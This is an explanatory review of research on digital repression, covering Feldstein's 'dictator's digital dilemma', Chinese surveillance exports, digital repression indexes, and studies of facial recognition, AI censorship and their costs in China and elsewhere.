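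Feldstein's excerpt *How the Dictator’s Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices* presents the book's best-known idea. A ruler wants the economic growth that a digital society brings and wants to know what people say online, but does not want to lose political control. China has handled this dilemma better than any other country. When Google and other companies were reluctant to censor on a mass scale, the government fostered Chinese alternatives that would. The home market was big enough for them to flourish, but few other dictators have that option.

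Thailand's government readily blocks websites, and it prosecutes critics under cyber libel laws and the law against insulting the monarchy. But it does not shut down the internet, because that would damage an economy that relies on it and might alienate the government's middle-class supporters. Paul Biya of Cameroon cut off the internet in the restive English-speaking regions but left it on in the rest of the country, where his support lies. Other governments keep the internet fairly open to avoid scaring off investors, and use trolls to drown out their critics.

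The dilemma explains which tool a ruler chooses better than it predicts how far the ruler will go. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) reports that Kenya's elected government cut off the internet for only about seven hours during protests over taxes in June 2024. Iran's rulers kept most of their country offline for 88 days in 2026. A government that fears for its survival may accept economic damage that the Thai government will not.

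Feldstein conceded that protesters sometimes win anyway, and named Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia. He suggested that most digital control takes years to build, so a ruler who miscalculates can face a crowd his methods were supposed to prevent, and that a protest is hard to contain once it has begun. Sudan is the best example of the three, because its government used digital repression heavily. Armenia's government had the sixth-lowest score in the ranking by Frantz and colleagues. In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh cut off the internet for the presidential election of December 2016, lost, and refused to leave. He went into exile the next month, after troops from neighbouring countries crossed the border. Voters and foreign soldiers contributed more to that result than online protest did.

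### Rulers' motives and Chinese exports

Feldstein agrees with Frantz on the general direction. He wrote in the book that "overall trends still favor governments", citing Diamond's change of view in support. They differ over what matters most in the spread of digital repression. In the collection edited by Ogden and Hagen, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor again stressed how easily a government can import the tools. In the preceding chapter, Feldstein complains that experts concentrate on supply and neglect why rulers want them. In Brazil, for example, blocking websites would provoke a backlash because the country has a tradition of free expression, so politicians have turned to disinformation. *Repressió digital*, a 2024 Catalan yearbook article by Feldstein and Brauer, connects the growth of digital repression with rising conflict and political insecurity.

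Feldstein's view of China's role has changed. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, published in January 2019, Feldstein (2019) wrote that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian and illiberal governments, and that this had become a key part of its geopolitical strategy. The index, published eight months later, already qualified this view. Chinese firms were selling to liberal democracies as much as to autocracies, and a Thai interior ministry official said that "China hasn't offered any AI" and that Thais had to ask for it. By 2023 Feldstein denied that China was the main driver. He saw little evidence of a grand strategy behind the exports, and officials he had interviewed said low prices were the most compelling reason to buy Chinese technology. In spyware, which infects a target's phone, companies from Europe, Israel and the United States sold far more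 than Chinese ones.

Other researchers still put China at the centre. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview published by Global Issues, calls China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. It says that Chinese companies' systems are in more than 100 countries and that Chinese law obliges those companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Even so, China may not be the main cause of the technology's spread, because the largest seller need not have created the demand. That depends on what buyers would have done without Chinese suppliers. Pakistan's government bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from the Canadian company Sandvine, and a Chinese firm has since exported censorship equipment to the country, according to Freedom House. The government seems to have already wanted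 such tools and been able to choose among suppliers.

Poorer states have less choice. Feldstein noted in his index study that Chinese loans helped countries such as Uganda, Laos and Kenya buy equipment they might not otherwise have obtained. He also cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Uganda later agreed to buy a $126 million facial recognition system from the company. For such countries, Frantz's emphasis on easy imports seems closer to the truth.

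The disagreement matters for policy. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor want democracies to tighten their laws so their companies do not enable abuses abroad. Feldstein thinks export controls alone will achieve little, because governments can build repressive systems out of commercial technology that is already widely available.

### The Digital Repression Index

Feldstein also publishes a Digital Repression Index, which covers all five techniques in his book. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025), released in November 2025, provides scores for 2005 to 2024. A January 2026 revision (Feldstein, 2026) added scores for 2004.

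Feldstein's index is not independent of Frantz's, because both draw on the Digital Society Project, which is part of V-Dem. Five of his eight variables are among the six that Frantz and her co-authors used. He leaves out their sixth, state-controlled social media platforms, and adds arrests for political content and the spread of false information by governments and by parties. The two studies use the same four variables for digital capacity.

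Feldstein found that digital repression rises with the repression of civil liberties, which Frantz and Kendall-Taylor described as consistent with their own argument. But both indexes rely on ratings by V-Dem's specialists, so any bias in those ratings will appear in both, and the second result adds little to the first when they agree. Feldstein's inventory and interviews are separate evidence, but they concern who has the tools and why, not how long regimes last. The new scores run seven years past the end of Frantz's sample, so researchers could use them to retest her survival result with the regimes that fell in Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria.

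### Recent uses of AI

The clearest evidence that AI can stop a protest before it starts comes from Russia. In *The other AI*, an interview with Feldstein, Gould recounts a March 2023 Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which found that facial recognition had contributed to hundreds of arrests. The authorities first used it to find people who had joined demonstrations, but after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began to intercept people on their way to protest. Diamond's method would miss protests prevented this way, and the court files cannot show how large they would have been.

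In China, language models are both a target of censorship and a means of it. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes 2023 rules that forbid generated content from inciting "subversion of state power" or damaging the national image. In practice, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output. A citizen who asks a Chinese chatbot about politics may therefore get an answer censored in advance.

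Platforms also use AI to censor people. China has more than a billion internet users, too many for human reviewers alone. According to a summary in the Carnegie Endowment's *How Governments Use Tech to Erode Democracy* (2026), AI working alongside human moderators can suppress posts proactively instead of deleting them afterwards. Law (2026), who draws on his experience as an activist and former legislator in Hong Kong in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, nevertheless believes that human ingenuity can still outpace AI. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese company had turned into a commercial product. If such systems are for sale, a small platform can meet the state's demands without building its own.

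OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system.

Governments can also use AI against critics who have left the country. The Iranian-American activist Masih Alinejad told Marcus Michaelsen, who wrote a chapter for Ogden and Hagen, that a single post on her campaign's page would bring 300 similar comments, many wishing her dead. A language model can write 300 different comments, which are harder to recognise as a coordinated attack. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on the leading AI companies to help stop repressive governments from misusing their products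 in this way.

Feldstein's recent work looks beyond dictatorships. In *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein 2025), he and McKenzie Carrier warned that the use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, could destroy institutions and remove accountability. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) named scale, speed and efficiency as the three advantages that AI gives autocrats. Loyalty, which came first on Feldstein's 2019 list, is not among them. They called AI a crucial tool of repression, but added that it also helps activists to organise, and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption.

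## Studies within countries: what digital control achieves and what it costs

A comparison of China with Chad cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of wealth, history and the strength of the state. Two Chinese counties make a better comparison because they share the same national rulers, laws and censors. If the police in one county get a new surveillance system several years before the police in the other, a researcher can check whether the two counties were changing in the same way before then and whether they differ afterwards. Suppose yearly arrests rise from 10 to 16 in the county with the system and from 10 to 12 in the county without it. Arrests would probably have risen by two anyway, so the system accounts for the other four. Social scientists call this method difference-in-differences.

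However, the result may not hold outside China, the subject of most of these studies. Daminov (2024) notes in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* that other autocracies would struggle to copy the Chinese model, which relies on domestic internet companies and a highly centralised network. Such studies also cannot test how long a regime lasts, because regimes fall nationally rather than in individual counties, and China has had the same regime since 1949. They can test whether digital control prevents unrest and helps the police find opponents, and the evidence mostly supports Frantz on both points.

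### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Their article, *AI-tocracy*, has the same title as the later censorship study by Cao and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with contracts under which local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition technology. The events came from a database that software compiles from news reports.

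Police purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest increased, so the places with the most of it might also have the most protests, even if it works. A simple comparison between places would therefore mislead. The four economists got around this problem by using the weather, which the police can't affect. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather helps determine whether unrest breaks out in a particular prefecture (the level of government between province and county). The economists tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

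An increase of one standard deviation in police purchases of facial recognition, a typical difference between prefectures, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result is probably not only due to some local governments being more competent or keener on new technology.

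Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so something else the police did in the same places might explain the result. Beraja and colleagues checked police hiring and the area's history of unrest, and neither explained it. The main estimate is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some protests may also have moved to a neighbouring prefecture. The study is still better evidence of prevention than the cross-national statistics, and it measures AI directly, unlike Frantz's index. The economists do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

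### Surveillance and targeted repression

A dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep almost everyone fairly content, for example by spending on welfare. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) tested this theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras.

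About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. Afterwards, county governments in those prefectures spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than those elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. Xu identified the 40 from awards the national police ministry gave for excellent work, so their police may already have been unusually capable or ambitious.

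The evidence on political prisoners is stronger. Between 2008 and 2012, camera systems began operating in 660 pilot counties and districts, which the authorities had spread fairly evenly across the provinces as demonstrations. The number of political prisoners in the pilot areas almost doubled relative to other areas, although from a very low base of 0.13 per county per year. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties that had completed the first phase. By 2017 the gap in prisoners had closed. Xu suggested that the police might have already arrested most dissidents, which would mean the system had worked, or that citizens had learned to hide, which would mean it had stopped working. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

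Xu's results support Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' explanation that digital repression is linked to violence because surveillance helps the police identify whom to arrest. The results do not suggest that surveillance makes policing cheaper. Xu argues that arresting a few people costs a ruler less than buying the support of many, and he limits this argument to stable dictatorships that do not depend on natural resources.

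In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) studied a much more violent setting, Syria's civil war, using software to sort records of killings into targeted ones, in which the killers had chosen the victim, and untargeted ones. Better internet access was associated with more targeted killing, and limited access with more indiscriminate violence. In a talk on an earlier stage of the research, Gohdes (2014) reported that one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

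Gohdes reasons that cutting off the internet makes it harder for the opposition to organise but deprives the government of information about whom to target. This is a real drawback of shutdowns, though her figures are correlations, and the army may have cut connections in places it already intended to bombard. Assad fell in 2024 despite having good information about his opponents.

### Fear and bad data

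Skeptics can argue either that digital control fails, so a ruler who relies on it is no safer, or that it works but is expensive, angers the public or leaves the ruler poorly informed. Most of the researchers who stress its limits hold the second view, which is compatible with much of Frantz's thesis because a ruler can keep power despite serious drawbacks.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI will not solve dictatorships' old problem of unreliable information. Officials falsify statistics when their careers depend on the figures, and software trained on false figures will repeat the errors. Few people in a dictatorship dare to point out such mistakes, as critics in a democracy can. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and thought that the political scientist Eddie Yang had since produced real evidence.

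Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. People who fear punishment do not post what they think, so the software has few examples to learn from of what it is supposed to catch. According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model was less accurate where there had been more censorship, and its accuracy dropped most in times of crisis, when people say what they really think. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal, though Law writes that outside data do not fully make up for the bias.

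So censorship makes censorship software worse, but data from free countries partly make up for this. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) warned that such data help to build AI for repression. According to the summary of their essay on the Journal of Democracy's *Margaret E. Roberts* page, "autocracies have the advantage".

Yang argued in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data alone would not solve the problem. That claim may now be too strong for censorship, because Yang's test came before today's language models. These have learned from huge amounts of uncensored text and can interpret many puns and allusions that a model trained only on Weibo would miss. But no model can read an opinion nobody has expressed, so a ruler may still not know how many people would join a protest once it began.

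Facial recognition hardly suffers from the problem, because fear changes what people write but not what they look like. Surveillance can even improve this technology. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced about 49 percent more software within two years of winning their first security contract in an area with recent unrest. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the result as a feedback loop in which states use the data they gather to improve their surveillance.

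In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise a different difficulty, that real opponents are rare. If ten people in a million are genuine threats and a system judges 99 percent of people correctly, it will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. If the police make the system less sensitive, it will flag fewer innocent people but miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian believe no technical progress can remove this dilemma.

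If the technology improves to 99.99 percent accuracy, however, the 10,000 false alarms fall to 100. Even the less accurate system reduces the number of people the police have to investigate by a factor of about 100. Some governments also do not mind punishing innocent people, as the mass internments in Xinjiang show. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to confirm that person's identity.

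### The people behind the machines

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues thought a dictator could import surveillance equipment and train a small staff to run it. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei instead traces the strength of Chinese surveillance to the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, and to a large network of informants. He estimated from local records that informants make up roughly 1 percent of the population, or more than ten million people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, similarly describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. If Pei is right, a foreign ruler who buys Chinese cameras gets only part of the system that makes them effective.

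Chinese censorship still needs people too. According to Law, AI scans posts first, and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents show that the surveillance systems China exports work similarly, with analysts reviewing the software's alerts and adjusting its sensitivity. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of keeping order in China. He cites a Taiwanese research institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion.

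A state that spends heavily on digital repression may still be saving money, because it might have spent even more without the technology. Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati make this point in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* about Xinjiang, where the authorities reportedly budgeted more than $1 billion for monitoring and detention in the first quarter of 2017. Beraja and colleagues provide more direct evidence of savings. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some patrol officers and created work for analysts.

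The AI of 2025 and 2026 threatens the analysts' jobs too. Much of their work is reading, such as deciding whether a flagged post is a joke or summarising a suspect's messages, and language models can now do a lot of it. Roberts told Truex in an interview in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that automation might ease the principal-agent problem. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, replied that the same models also generate far more text for the state to sort through, and nobody yet knows the net effect.

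This weakens Pei's argument more for office work than for other kinds of work. A language model cannot overhear a conversation in a dormitory unless somebody has a phone or microphone there, and it cannot visit a dissident at home to deliver a warning. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human reviewers slow the system down, but without them a small error rate can produce thousands of wrongful accusations across a country.

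### Backlash and cost

In September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Most of its users in mainland China had shown no interest in politics. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the block led millions of people to acquire virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around it. The VPNs also gave them access to sites that the government had blocked for years. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, read censored political pages on Wikipedia and began to follow Chinese activists.

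The backlash came from people who had suddenly lost something they used every day. Long-standing censorship provokes much less resistance. For their 2019 article *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around the censors. They reported that nearly half the students never used the tools, and that almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. A government that blocks services before they become popular can therefore avoid much of the backlash that Hobbs and Roberts found.

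Surveillance may provoke even less resistance than censorship. Xu described an experiment on this in a talk listed in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022). Digital and in-person surveillance both deterred political participation, but he concluded that digital surveillance could expand rapidly without much opposition because it is unintrusive. Guo and Kostka add in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that governments largely conceal digital control and that propaganda makes it seem normal. But Steinberg and colleagues note that surveillance may not deter people who do not know about it. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that visible surveillance makes people more obedient at first, but less so as they get used to it and reconsider the risks.

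China's "zero-covid" policy made digital control impossible to ignore. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. That November, people demonstrated against the lockdowns in several cities, many holding blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed its rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of digital control producing unrest, but people had reason to hate the lockdowns with or without an app. The authorities later detained some of the protesters, and the government stayed in power after giving up the policy.

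Shutdowns do more obvious economic damage. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, estimated that government shutdowns cost the world economy $7.69 billion in 2024, including $1.62 billion in Pakistan, or about 0.4 percent of that country's yearly output. The site has a commercial interest in the subject, and it calculated the figures with a formula based on the length of each outage and the size of the online economy. The figures are also for the whole country's loss, and most of that falls on businesses and workers, not on the ruler. In her chapter for Ogden and Hagen, Jaclyn Kerr describes the dictator's digital dilemma in terms of political and economic trade-offs. A ruler who fears losing office may readily accept a loss of this size, as Iran's long blackouts suggest.

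The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, argues that such costs make digital autocracies strong yet brittle. It says dictators adopt digital control because they are insecure, and that they increasingly depend on information technology for economic growth and for running the state. It predicts that this dependence will become their "Achilles' Heel". The argument makes sense for shutdowns, which do more damage as more payments and public services move online. But a regime's survival so far cannot refute this prediction, just as it cannot refute Diamond's prediction about Iran.

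### Tools and intentions

Some autocracies with advanced technology make little use of covert repression, while some poorly equipped ones use it heavily. Covert repression means less visible, non-violent methods such as surveillance, censorship and disinformation. To find out why its use varies this way, Daminov studied 83 non-democratic regimes using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome instead of estimating the average effect of each condition.

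High levels of covert repression depended more on a history of violent repression than on widespread use of the internet and social media, which was not enough on its own. Regimes with that history used heavy covert repression if internet use was also widespread, as in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, if they had strong links to other autocracies, or if they did not base their claim to rule on law and procedure. The last two combinations did not require widespread internet use.

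Daminov's study has the usual weaknesses of cross-country comparisons. It also measured how many citizens were online, not what equipment the state owned, and a government can buy spyware even where few people have internet access. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that compares different types of regime, comes closer to testing whether governments with the capacity for digital repression use it. It reports that democracies have more of this capacity than autocracies but generally hold back from using it, except under illiberal leaders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and lowers their cost, but does not create them.

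None of this contradicts Frantz's main claim, because her index measures what governments do with technology, not what they could do. Daminov's emphasis on past violence and Frantz's finding that increases in violence did not predict later digital repression can also both be true, though they seem to conflict. Frantz and colleagues tracked changes within each regime from year to year, whereas Daminov compared regimes with different histories. A government that has relied on a brutal police force for decades may take up digital repression without first becoming more violent.
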